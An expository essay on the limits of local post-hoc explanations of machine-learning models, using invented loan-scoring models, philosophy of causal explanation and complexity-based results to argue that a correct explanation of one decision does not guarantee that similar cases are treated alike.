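# Why local explanations of black-box models do not guarantee that similar cases are treated alike

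## What a local explanation says, and what it means to treat similar cases alike

A local explanation explains why a machine-learning model gave one output for one input, such as why it refused a loan application or marked an X-ray as suspicious. Demand for these explanations has grown as lenders, hospitals and courts have come to rely on models that few people can understand. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an existing legal right to an explanation.

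People who ask for an explanation of one decision often want to learn about other decisions too. A regulator who learns why a model refused one applicant would like to conclude that it will treat similar applicants the same way. Whether that follows depends on what explanation methods compute and on what makes two cases similar.

### Models, black boxes and kinds of explanation

A model here is a function that takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and returns an output such as a label or a score. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) note in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that a learning algorithm builds this function from past examples, so nobody needs to have written the rule down. For a loan, the input x might include an applicant's income and debts, and the output f(x) might be a credit score that the lender compares with a cut-off.

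A model is a black box if people can observe its outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A three-line rule that a company keeps secret is therefore a black box to applicants. A neural network is a black box to nearly everybody even if it is published, and small networks are no exception. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained one to predict law students' first-year grades from only three facts about each student, and it had 941 weights.

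A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all possible inputs, while a local explanation covers a single output. The two can differ and both be correct. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to recognise points inside a triangle. Both coordinates mattered equally over the whole dataset, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depended almost entirely on one of them.

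Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models, such as a short list of if-then rules, are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls this explanation by design. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is built. The methods below are all local and post-hoc.

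### Four explanations of one refusal

A hypothetical loan applicant has an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000. The lender's model, which she cannot see, computes her score as twice her income minus four times her debts, both in thousands of pounds. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. She scores 60 − 40 = 20, so the lender refuses her.

**The gradient.** Baehrens and colleagues proposed explaining a prediction by the slope of the function at the input x₀:

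∇f(x₀) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d), evaluated at x₀

The gradient measures how fast, and in which direction, the output would change if each feature moved by a tiny amount. Here it is (2, −4), so an extra £1,000 of income raises the score by two points and an extra £1,000 of debt lowers it by four. Strictly, the gradient describes only the point itself. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe it as a model fitted to a domain of size zero. For images, researchers often display the gradient as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would most influence the output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

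**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from a neighbourhood instead of a point. Their method generates many altered copies z of the input, runs the model on each, gives the copies closest to the original the most weight, and fits a simple model g to the results:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g) ], with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

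Here z′ is a human-readable version of z, D is a distance, σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω penalises explanations too complicated to read. LIME reports the simple model, usually a linear one, that best approximates the black box near the input. If the method varies our applicant's income and debts directly, the fit recovers the weights 2 and −4.

The procedure involves two choices that are easy to overlook. The first is to generate the copies at random, which adds sampling uncertainty to the explanation, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out. The second is how to vary the features. The original version of LIME switches them on and off, which makes sense for a word in a document but not for a salary. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that the only way to "remove" a salary from a loan application is to substitute another valid one, and it is unclear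 which.

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the d features, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in the set S are fixed at the applicant's values:

φⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

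SHAP reports how much each feature moved the output away from the average output, averaged over every order in which one could reveal the features. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £8,000, which makes the average score 48. Setting income to our applicant's level lowers this by 20 and setting debts to hers lowers it by 8, so her score is 48 − 20 − 8 = 20. The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. The −20 measures the effect of her income relative to the average applicant's, though it is easy to misread as a forecast of what a small raise would do.

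**The counterfactual.** Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output. In their formula y′ is the desired output and d a distance:

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The result is one alternative input, as close as possible to the real one, on which the model would have decided differently. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that would have been granted at £45,000. The invented model above fits this example, since an income of £45,000 gives 90 − 40 = 50. But the applicant could also have reached 50 by cutting her debts by £7,500, which is the smaller change in pounds. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies across people. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £4,000, the raise comes to 1.5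 units and the debt reduction to nearly 1.9, so the raise becomes the explanation. A careless choice of distance can have worse effects. On the law-school data, plain squared distance produced counterfactual students with grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

How much a counterfactual reveals about other applicants depends on how the software found it. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if it is the nearest input with a different label, because everyone closer to the applicant than that must get the same decision as the applicant. Practical algorithms return a nearby input with a different label, but not necessarily the nearest. Such a weak counterfactual reveals nothing about anyone else, including people who fall between it and the applicant.

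All four methods look good in this example because the invented model is linear, so each feature has the same effect everywhere. Günther and colleagues observe that the reassuring theorems about LIME and SHAP come from simple settings like this one, but people mostly want explanations for very different models.

### When two cases count as similar

Consistent treatment means giving similar outputs to inputs that are similar in the respects that matter for the task. The standard formal version comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and goes by the name of individual fairness. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome. It must satisfy, for every pair of people x and y,

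D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand and D how different their outcome probabilities are. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) writes the condition with an explicit constant, d(f(X), f(X′)) ≤ L · d(X, X′), so that outputs may differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If two applicants stand at a distance of 0.1, L is 1 and one of them has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 50% and 70%.

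A hard cut-off fails this test for people just either side of it, because one is certain to get the loan and the other is certain to be refused. That is a reason to work with probabilities, as Dwork and colleagues do, or to apply the condition to scores. Satisfying the condition also doesn't ensure good decisions, since a lender who gives everybody the same 50% chance of a loan satisfies it.

It covers every pair, which makes it demanding. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) allows a small slack τ in the inequality, and still finds that no method based on sampling can guarantee it for the whole population. (SHAP has a property that Lundberg and Lee call "consistency", but it is a different thing. It compares the explanations of two models on the same input, whereas consistent treatment compares one model's outputs on two inputs.)

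Whether a model treats similar cases alike depends on d, the measure of similarity. This measure cannot come from the model, because any model would pass if it set its own standard. It also cannot simply be the distance between feature values. Two applicants may report identical incomes and debts while one of them holds a contract that ends next month. Two photographs of a road may differ in only a few dozen pixels, but those pixels may show a child. Wachter and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which image classifiers give different labels to pictures that are the same for every human purpose, because of alterations people can barely see.

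Dwork and colleagues therefore want the measure to be public, open to dispute and typically imposed from outside, for example by a regulator. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) says that defining an agreed measure would seemingly require first solving a non-trivial fairness problem, and *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people "an essentially contested construct". *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) says that the need for a task-specific measure has kept individual fairness out of practical use, and proposes approximating one by asking a knowledgeable human arbiter to judge a limited number of cases.

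The idea is still useful despite this difficulty. People can agree that two applicants who differ by £50 of income are alike without a complete measure of creditworthiness, and one such pair with wildly different scores is enough to show a violation. The lack of a complete measure is a problem when certifying that no such pair exists. LIME and the counterfactual method also use distances chosen for technical convenience. LIME's default for images, for example, is ordinary geometric distance between inputs. An explanation that holds throughout a neighbourhood defined by such a distance may still miss cases that a loan officer would call similar.

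### Faithful, valid nearby, right

Discussions of explanation tend to run together three questions that can have different answers for the same decision.

One question is whether the explanation is faithful at the point, meaning that it correctly reflects what the model computes for this input. An explanation can match the model's output without being faithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists built a linear model of its scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", since a perfect one would simply be the model. That is persuasive for stand-ins meant to replace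 the whole model, but not for an exactly computed gradient, which describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input. Günther and colleagues point out that even repeating the model's output as its own "explanation" is perfectly faithful, though it tells the applicant nothing.

An explanation that is correct for one applicant may not hold for similar applicants. Suppose the lender's model follows the rule above, except that it takes 40 points off anyone earning between £31,000 and £33,000, which it learned from a few old defaults. For the applicant on £30,000, the correct gradient is still (2, −4) and the correct counterfactual is still an income of £45,000. If one applicant in a hundred falls in the band, the SHAP value for her income moves from −20 to −19.6. LIME's explanation would reflect the deduction only if enough of its weighted copies fell in the band. Yet a second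 applicant with the same debts and £2,000 more income scores −16 instead of 24.

Real methods often run into milder versions of this. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though they add that LIME can estimate how well its explanation fits the model on the copies and show the user the result. Wachter and colleagues fitted lines to a single curve around one fixed point and found that widening the range could turn a rising line into a falling one. The line with the curve's exact slope at that point predicted a score of −10 for an input whose true score was 91.5. Unlike the four methods above, some methods, such as anchors and sufficient explanations, state the range of inputs they are meant to cover.

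For the law-school network, Wachter and colleagues asked what changes would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. When race was restricted to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. A white student reading their own explanation would have found no sign that the model used race. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected that decision, but the absence of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

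A decision can be wrong even if its explanation is faithful and similar cases are treated alike. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which is agreement with the black box, from accuracy, which is agreement with the truth. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A faithful explanation would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and the same might have held for every similar patient. Using the model to decide who needed urgent care would still have been a dangerous mistake.

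Explanations are useful in cases like that one, since a doctor who sees asthma listed as a protective factor will object. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The accuracy figure hid the fault, but LIME's explanation of a single message exposed it by showing that the classifier had relied on words such as "Posting", part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were labelled "Atheism".

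## The argument, from one explained event to a claim about similar events

### Explanations as a substitute for exhaustive testing

Nobody can test a self-driving car in every situation it will meet. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give this as one of the main reasons for wanting explanations. Engineers cannot list every check that safe driving requires, or every way a credit score might discriminate. In such cases, they write, interpretability is "a popular fallback", because if the system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether the reasoning is sound. They think some systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance, can do without explanations because engineers have studied and validated them well enough to trust them.

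Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, apply the idea to driving. They call explanation a "fallback solution" for models that nobody can test exhaustively, but add that insurers and certification bodies need guarantees. According to another survey, *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), explanations should make auditing easier and so help assure safety. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, say that if explanation tools suggest a system decides much as humans do in the same field, a regulator might accept this as adequate assurance about situations the system has never met.

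The argument only works if what people learn from the cases they examined carries over to the cases they didn't. Reed and colleagues have doubts about this. They find that explaining a decision after the event is often possible, but a regulator needs an explanation in advance, which is much harder. Engineers might train a vehicle for Canadian roads to recognise moose and bears, and might even be able to explain how it will react to them, but they could only guess how it would react to a peacock.

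The argument against relying on local explanations applies even to inputs that closely resemble the explained one, not only to obviously unfamiliar inputs such as a peacock.

### How far "local" is supposed to reach

Researchers disagree about whether a local explanation covers neighbouring cases. Guidotti and colleagues define the task as giving the reasons for the model's choice on one instance. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) defines "local" as the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of that instance. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta and Frost (2022) say that a local explanation accounts for one prediction "and perhaps also" for what the model does nearby.

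Practical advice has the same ambiguity. *Introduction to Local Explanations*, a set of slides for a machine-learning course at LMU Munich, lists "How does the model decide for observations that are similar to x?" among the questions that local methods can address. Microsoft's guidance for designers of AI products warns them not to imply that the explanation of one decision might apply to others, yet it also says that explaining single decisions helps users predict the system's behaviour. To make such predictions without overgeneralizing, a user would need to know which other cases each explanation covers.

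Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, want to build a global explanation from many local ones, which requires the local ones to generalise. They accept that a model's decision boundary, which separates the inputs it approves from those it refuses, may be arbitrarily complex overall. But they explicitly assume "a high chance" that the boundary is clear and simple near any data point, and a high chance that similar data points can be explained in similar ways.

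Pedreschi and colleagues defend this by appealing to overfitting, which happens when a model memorises quirks of its training data and then does badly on new cases. They argue that a model with a complicated boundary around every training example would probably be overfitting, and they are only concerned with good models that don't overfit.

This is reasonable to expect in typical cases, but the defence doesn't establish the whole assumption. It is evidence against a model whose boundary is complicated everywhere, but not against one whose boundary is simple around most points and strange around a few. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 falls in a region where the model behaves strangely. Even if the model gets every one of those applicants wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, which few tests would detect. A high chance of simplicity still allows for such exceptions, and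 they are what worries someone deciding whether to release the system.

### The argument in steps

The argument has no single originator. Mittelstadt and colleagues come closest to stating it outright. They write that local explanations by definition hold "only for a specific decision", and that approximations of this kind may provide "false assurances" because they are often inaccurate outside their domain. Microsoft's warning to designers is a practical version, and the peacock is a legal scholar's version. Written out in full, the reasoning goes:

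1. A local explanation is a statement about what a model does at one input.
2. Many different models fit that statement.
3. Some of those models treat a similar input differently.
4. So the statement can be true of a model that treats similar cases differently, and it does not entail consistent treatment.

This argument holds even if the explanation is correct. It therefore differs from Rudin's argument, which *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats, that explanations of black boxes must be unfaithful. It also differs from the complaint, which *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) attributes to critics, that post-hoc explanations merely rationalise a system's outputs.

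Better methods might answer those objections. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that saliency maps sometimes highlight road edges that the driving system never used, which gives people a "false sense of security". It proposes that the system produce its action and a verbal rationale in the same computation. But even if every rationale were true, an explanation of why the car braked at one crossing would not guarantee that it would brake at a similar one.

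### Two lenders with the same explanation

A single case where one statement is true and another is false shows that the first does not entail the second. The loan models of two invented lenders provide such a case. Amounts are in thousands of pounds, and both lenders refuse anyone who scores below zero.

Model A: score = income − debt − 10

Model B: score = income − debt − 10 + bump, where

bump = 8 · exp(1 − 1/(1 − 4r²)) if r < 0.5, and 0 otherwise

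Here r is the applicant's distance from the point where income is 31 and debt is 25. The bump adds 8 points there and falls smoothly to zero at a distance of £500. Beyond that distance, the two models are identical.

| Income | Debt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | −5, refused | −5, refused |
| 31 | 25 | −4, refused | 4, approved |
| 32 | 25 | −3, refused | −3, refused |

An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £25,000 asks why she was refused. She is £1,000 away from the centre of the bump, so it doesn't affect her score or the gradient there, which is (1, −1) in both models. Under either model, the lender can truthfully tell her that a small increase in income would raise her score by one point per £1,000, that a small increase in debt would lower it at the same rate, and that she would have got the loan on an income of £35,000. But under Model B, an applicant with the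 same debts who earns £31,000 gets the loan, while one who earns £32,000 does not.

LIME would probably miss the bump too. If it spread 1,000 copies evenly across incomes and debts within £5,000 of hers, only about eight would land inside the bump, so the fitted line would hardly move.

A strong counterfactual, meaning the nearest input that gets a different decision, would distinguish the two models. The nearest approved applicant under Model A earns £2,500 more and owes £2,500 less, a distance of about 3.5, while the nearest under Model B is less than 1 away. The counterfactual reveals this difference because it implies that everyone closer gets the same decision, which can only be established by searching the whole area. It would still miss the bump if the bump were moved to an income of 35 and a debt of 29, because that distance of 6.4 is farther than the counterfactual. Explanations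 with proven guarantees, such as the stability certificates discussed in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), also apply beyond a single case because they make claims about a set of inputs.

The argument concerns only what a local explanation logically guarantees, so it holds even though Model B is contrived and no lender would design it. How much the argument should worry people depends on whether trained models have pockets like this. Some do have surprising ones. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites Tesla software that mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down in the middle of the highway. Buijsman says such mistakes generally come to light only through extensive testing, because people don't understand the systems well enough to anticipate them.

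Anyone who calls Model B contrived is also relying on outside knowledge about how lenders' models behave. Suppose an auditor knows that the score never changes by more than 4 points for each £1,000 of distance between two applicants. The neighbour on £31,000 could then score at most −5 + 4 = −1, so the auditor could be sure of a refusal. This is the Lipschitz condition again, and any limit below 5 points per £1,000 would be enough here. Model B far exceeds such a limit, because the bump climbs 8 points in £500.

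The inference from one applicant to the next can be valid if we know a limit on how fast the score changes, but the explanation doesn't supply that limit. A gradient shows how steep the score is at one point, and the model may be far steeper £1,000 away. Günther and colleagues' theorems on informative explanations show precisely how much depends on what people already know about the model.

### Does every explanation contain a general rule?

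Philosophers had studied the step from one event to a class of events long before anyone applied it to machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "The drought caused the famine", a claim about one drought, with "Drowsy driving causes crashes", a claim about drowsy driving in general. Philosophers call the first kind of claim singular, or token, causation and the second general, or type, causation. Under Model B, the singular claim "Her debts caused this refusal" is true, but the general claim "Debts like hers cause refusals at this bank" has exceptions.

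One reply is that a real explanation always contains a generalisation, whether stated or not. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by deriving it from a law and the particular circumstances, which shows that the event was to be expected. Chart's *Covering Law Explanation* describes explanation, on this view, as a prediction made after the fact. Properly explaining one refusal would then involve predicting others.

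The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts a counterexample from Michael Scriven. The statement that bumping the desk with a knee caused an inkwell to tip over seems to explain the spill perfectly well, yet it mentions no law. Hempel answered that the word "caused" implies a law, a regularity linking knee impacts to the tipping of inkwells. Without that implied law, the statement would report only that one event followed another.

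If Hempel was right that explaining an event requires a general law, then the law for a loan decision is the model itself, since the model fixes the score for every possible applicant. Model A and Model B are two such laws, and the refusal follows from either, so knowing that some law covers her case doesn't tell the applicant which one it is.

In Donald Davidson's version of the view, a singular causal claim implies that a law exists, but people can be entitled to make the claim without knowing the law. McGinn, in *Causal Universals*, likewise holds that every causal relation falls under a law, though the law may describe the events in quite different terms from the causal claim. For a fixed model without randomness, the only guaranteed generalisation is that people with exactly the same inputs get exactly the same score, and this holds for both Model A and Model B.

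The lender could state a broader rule, such as "We refuse everyone whose income exceeds their debts by less than £10,000." This rule covers the neighbours, but it is false under Model B, and examining the first applicant's refusal would not reveal that. So a hidden law doesn't help us predict other decisions, and once the law is stated, we need evidence from other decisions to support it.

Some rules used in explanations also have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mendel's law of segregation, by which each of two alternative forms of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a sex cell. Biologists use the law widely to explain evolution, although they know of exceptions. A rule can evidently explain most cases without being reliable enough to certify all of them.

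Woodward (1986), in *Are Singular Causal Explanations Implicit Covering-Law Explanations?*, rejects Hempel's answer altogether. On Woodward's account, "The short circuit caused the fire" explains the fire because it conveys, roughly, that the fire would not have happened without the short circuit. Knowing general laws helps to supply this information but is not necessary. Counterfactual explanations of loan decisions fit this account closely. "You would have got the loan on an income of £35,000" states a condition that would have changed this applicant's result, and it implies nothing about the neighbour on £31,000.

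### No guarantee, but some evidence

Mittelstadt and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that local explanations "do not provide evidence of the trustworthiness or acceptability of the model overall". This does not follow from the four steps, because a statement can make a conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it.

In the loan example, suppose an auditor knows only that the first applicant scored −5, and is considering Model C as well as Models A and B. Model C ignores debts, and its score is ten times income, minus 305. It also gives the first applicant −5, but it gives the neighbour on £31,000 a score of 5 and approves the loan. Before seeing any explanation, the auditor puts the probability of Model A at 60%, Model B at 10% and Model C at 30%. Only Model A refuses the neighbour, so the auditor's probability of a second refusal is 60%.

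The lender now reveals that the gradient is (1, −1). Model C's gradient is (10, 0), so the auditor can rule it out. The probability of Model A rises to 60/70, or about 86%, and so does the probability that the neighbour will be refused. The explanation is therefore evidence that the two applicants will be treated alike.

The explanation does not, however, help the auditor distinguish Model A from Model B. Model A was six times as likely as Model B before the explanation and still is afterwards. The probability of Model B has risen from 10% to 14%. More gradients from applicants outside the bump would not help, however many the auditor collected. Running the model on the neighbour would settle the question immediately, but only if the auditor thought to try that neighbour.

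Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that approximations can be extremely useful to experts who know where they hold. Within that range, an expert can use an approximation to predict what would happen if the data were different. But they complain that researchers in the field generally avoid testing their approximations and working out where they stop being accurate.

Comparing several cases can also provide evidence of which features mattered to a prediction. *BELLA* (2023), which introduces a method for explaining predictions from tables of data, acknowledges that a single prediction cannot establish this, because the model could have made it at random. If several data points with similar features get similar predictions, it is reasonable to infer that those features may have contributed. That inference depends on the model's outputs for all of those points.

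Agreement between explanations is harder to interpret. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) presents LINEX, a method whose explanations for neighbouring examples are much more consistent than LIME's. This doesn't establish that the model treats those neighbours consistently, because LINEX is built to favour features whose influence stays steady throughout a neighbourhood, and some of the agreement may come from the method. Even exact agreement can mislead, since the applicants on £30,000 and £32,000 have identical gradients under Model B although the exception lies between them.

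Explanations are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. The LMU slides include a well-known example of a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. LIME highlighted the snow in the background of the pictures, and the conclusion in the slides is that the classifier is a snow detector. A single faithful explanation is enough to expose a fault by showing that one decision rested on snow. The broader claim that the classifier is a snow detector goes beyond the explained pictures, but it is easy to check by testing the classifier on a picture of a husky in snow.

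*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations of language models fail, recommends using interpretability findings in a similar way. Studies of what happens inside a model when it refuses a harmful request can suggest tests of whether the safeguard withstands other attacks, but do not certify that the model is safe. Reed and colleagues similarly hope that explanation tools will find edge cases where a system acts unexpectedly.

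According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet offer robust assurances of that kind for general-purpose AI. The auditor in the loan example could calculate the 86% figure only because there were three models to choose from. For a real black box, an enormous number of models may fit the same explanation.

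## How little one explanation rules out when the model may be complex

Ruling out one of three models helped the auditor in the loan example, but when there are infinitely many candidates, ruling out some of them may leave a set just as varied as before. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, by Günther and colleagues, shows when this happens for several common kinds of local explanation. The paper first appeared in August 2025 as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

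### Measuring what an explanation rules out

The theory starts from what people know before they receive an explanation. Let F be the set of all functions that the model f might be. For someone who knows that the lender uses short decision trees, F contains only those. For someone who knows very little, it might contain every differentiable function, meaning every function that has a gradient everywhere. Once the applicant x₀ learns her output, only the functions that agree with it remain:

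F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

The explanation then narrows this set to the functions that would have produced both the same output and the same explanation:

F_explain = { g in F_predict : g has the same explanation at x₀ as f }

An explanation that only repeats that the output was f(x₀) is useless in the sense that it rules out no models beyond those the output already rules out. A plausible story that the lender invents without looking at the model is equally useless, because the lender could tell the same story whatever the model was.

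Most real explanations do rule out some functions, so the question is whether F_explain is meaningfully smaller than F_predict. Both sets are usually infinite, so counting doesn't help. Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory that measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. Draw n inputs from the data, toss a coin to give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the set whose outputs match the labels best:

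Rₙ(F) = average over inputs and coin tosses of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ · g(xᵢ) ]

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity can be at most 1. It reaches 1 when the set can match every pattern of coin tosses, in which case knowing that the model belongs to the set says nothing about its outputs on those inputs. A set with a single function has complexity 0, since one fixed function matches random labels no better than chance. An explanation is informative if

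Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1, its output at 0 is 0, and n is 1. If we know that the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, the best line reaches a value of |x₁| at the sampled input. This averages 0.5, so the complexity is 0.5. Learning the gradient at 0 identifies the line and reduces the complexity to 0. If we know only that the model is differentiable and stays between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1, because some such function is 0 at 0 and equals the coin's label at the sampled input. The complexity is still 1 after we learn the gradient.

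Decision trees show that an explanation can rule out infinitely many functions without reducing complexity. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds £30,000, and gives the same output to every case in the same final group, or leaf. Its gradient is therefore zero except exactly at a cut-off. Learning that the gradient is zero at the applicant's values rules out the trees with a cut-off exactly there. But for each of those trees, another with a very slightly different cut-off gives the same outputs on all the sampled inputs, so the complexity is unchanged.

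### Why a gradient may reveal nothing about the neighbours

The proof for differentiable functions uses a similar trick. Take any function g that agrees with the model's output at x₀ but has a different gradient there. If the data are continuous, a random sample will almost surely not include x₀ itself, so we can draw a ball of some small radius ε around x₀ that contains none of the sampled inputs. Now build a new function that

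- equals f within a distance of ε/2 from x₀,
- equals g everywhere farther away than ε,
- and joins the two smoothly in between.

The new function has the right gradient at x₀ because it is identical to f near x₀. It also equals g at every sampled input, so it fits the random labels equally well. This works for every g and every sample, however large, so learning the gradient cannot reduce the complexity. Model B in the loan example kept the applicant's surroundings and changed only one spot nearby, whereas the proof lets the function change everywhere outside a tiny patch around the applicant.

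Functions that look tame can cause the same problem. Polynomials are among the best-behaved functions in mathematics, but if they can be of any degree, one of them will pass through any finite list of points and still have the required gradient at x₀. Günther and colleagues prove the same result for functions that never stray more than a small distance from a straight line. An example is

f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x), with slope f′(x) = 1 + 10 · cos(1000x)

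This function never differs from the line x by more than 0.01, so it would look straight on a graph of ordinary size. Its slope is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 0.00314. From a correct gradient explanation, one applicant would conclude that raising the feature by one unit adds 11 points, and an almost identical applicant would conclude that it subtracts 9. The real effect is a gain of about 1 point in both cases. The slope is negative at about 47% of all inputs, although the function rises overall. LIME would do better here if it spread its copies over a range much wider than the individual wiggles, because the fitted line would then have a slope close to 1.

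The model gives these two applicants nearly identical scores, 0 and 0.00314, even though their explanations contradict each other. Comparing explanations is therefore not enough to prove that a model treats two applicants consistently or inconsistently.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP has this problem too, even though it uses the model's outputs for people all over the dataset. To compute the SHAP values of an applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £25,000, the method combines her income with other people's debts and her debts with other people's incomes. Someone who earns £31,000 and owes £26,000 shares neither figure with her, so their score affects her explanation only through the overall average. A deep enough decision tree can put that person in a tiny leaf of their own and give them any score, with almost no effect on the average. Günther and colleagues show that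 a tree can do this for every input in a sample at once without changing the applicant's SHAP values at all.

An explanation rules out even less when the model has many features. With 20 features, SHAP gives the applicant 20 numbers, but it computes them from more than a million averages, one for each set of features, and many combinations of averages produce the same 20 numbers. SHAP may also run the model on inputs that never occur, such as ones where two features differ even though they are always equal in real data. Changing the model's outputs on those inputs can change the SHAP values without affecting any real person's decision.

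An anchor is a rule such as "applicants with incomes under £32,000 and debts over £20,000 are refused", together with its precision, the share of cases covered by the rule that get the stated decision. Günther and colleagues find a sharp difference between anchors with 100% precision and all others, and a similar one between strong counterfactuals, which guarantee that nobody closer to the applicant gets a different decision, and weak ones. A weak counterfactual fixes the model's decision at just one more point, which a flexible set of functions can match along with all the others.

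| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be any... | Informative if the model is known to be... |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable function, or polynomial of any degree | a function with limited gradient and curvature |
| SHAP | decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
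| Weak counterfactual | differentiable function, or decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | (no such result) | a decision tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Strong counterfactual | (no such result) | a differentiable function or decision tree, with no further limit |

The explanations in the last two rows do well because they describe a whole region of inputs. None of the negative results depends on a dishonest lender or on errors in computing the explanations. Günther and colleagues note that if each explanation is non-informative, any number of them together will be too.

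### How a limit on curvature turns a gradient into a guarantee

The positive results show what kind of background knowledge would be enough. Günther and colleagues first limited how steep the model can be and found that this does not make gradients informative. This limit does protect an applicant's neighbours, as in the loan example, but the protection comes from the limit and her score. The gradient might be completely different a tiny distance away, so learning hers adds nothing.

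The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit β on how fast it can change, which is a limit on the model's curvature:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x − y‖

At a distance t from x₀, the slope can then be at most ‖∇f(x₀)‖ + βt. Adding this up along a straight path of length r gives a limit on how much the output can change, known as a Taylor bound:

|f(y) − f(x₀)| ≤ ‖∇f(x₀)‖ · r + (β/2) · r²

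Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above 0. An applicant has a score of 0.5, the gradient there has length 1, and β is 2. At distance r from the applicant, the score can reach 0 only if r + r² is at least 0.5, which requires r to be at least (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366. Everyone closer than that must therefore get the loan.

The guaranteed radius depends on the gradient's length. It would fall to about 0.22 if the length were 2 and rise to about 0.71 if the length were 0. The gradient's direction also matters. For people who differ from the applicant in exactly the direction that raises the score fastest, the same reasoning guarantees approval out to a distance of about 1.37.

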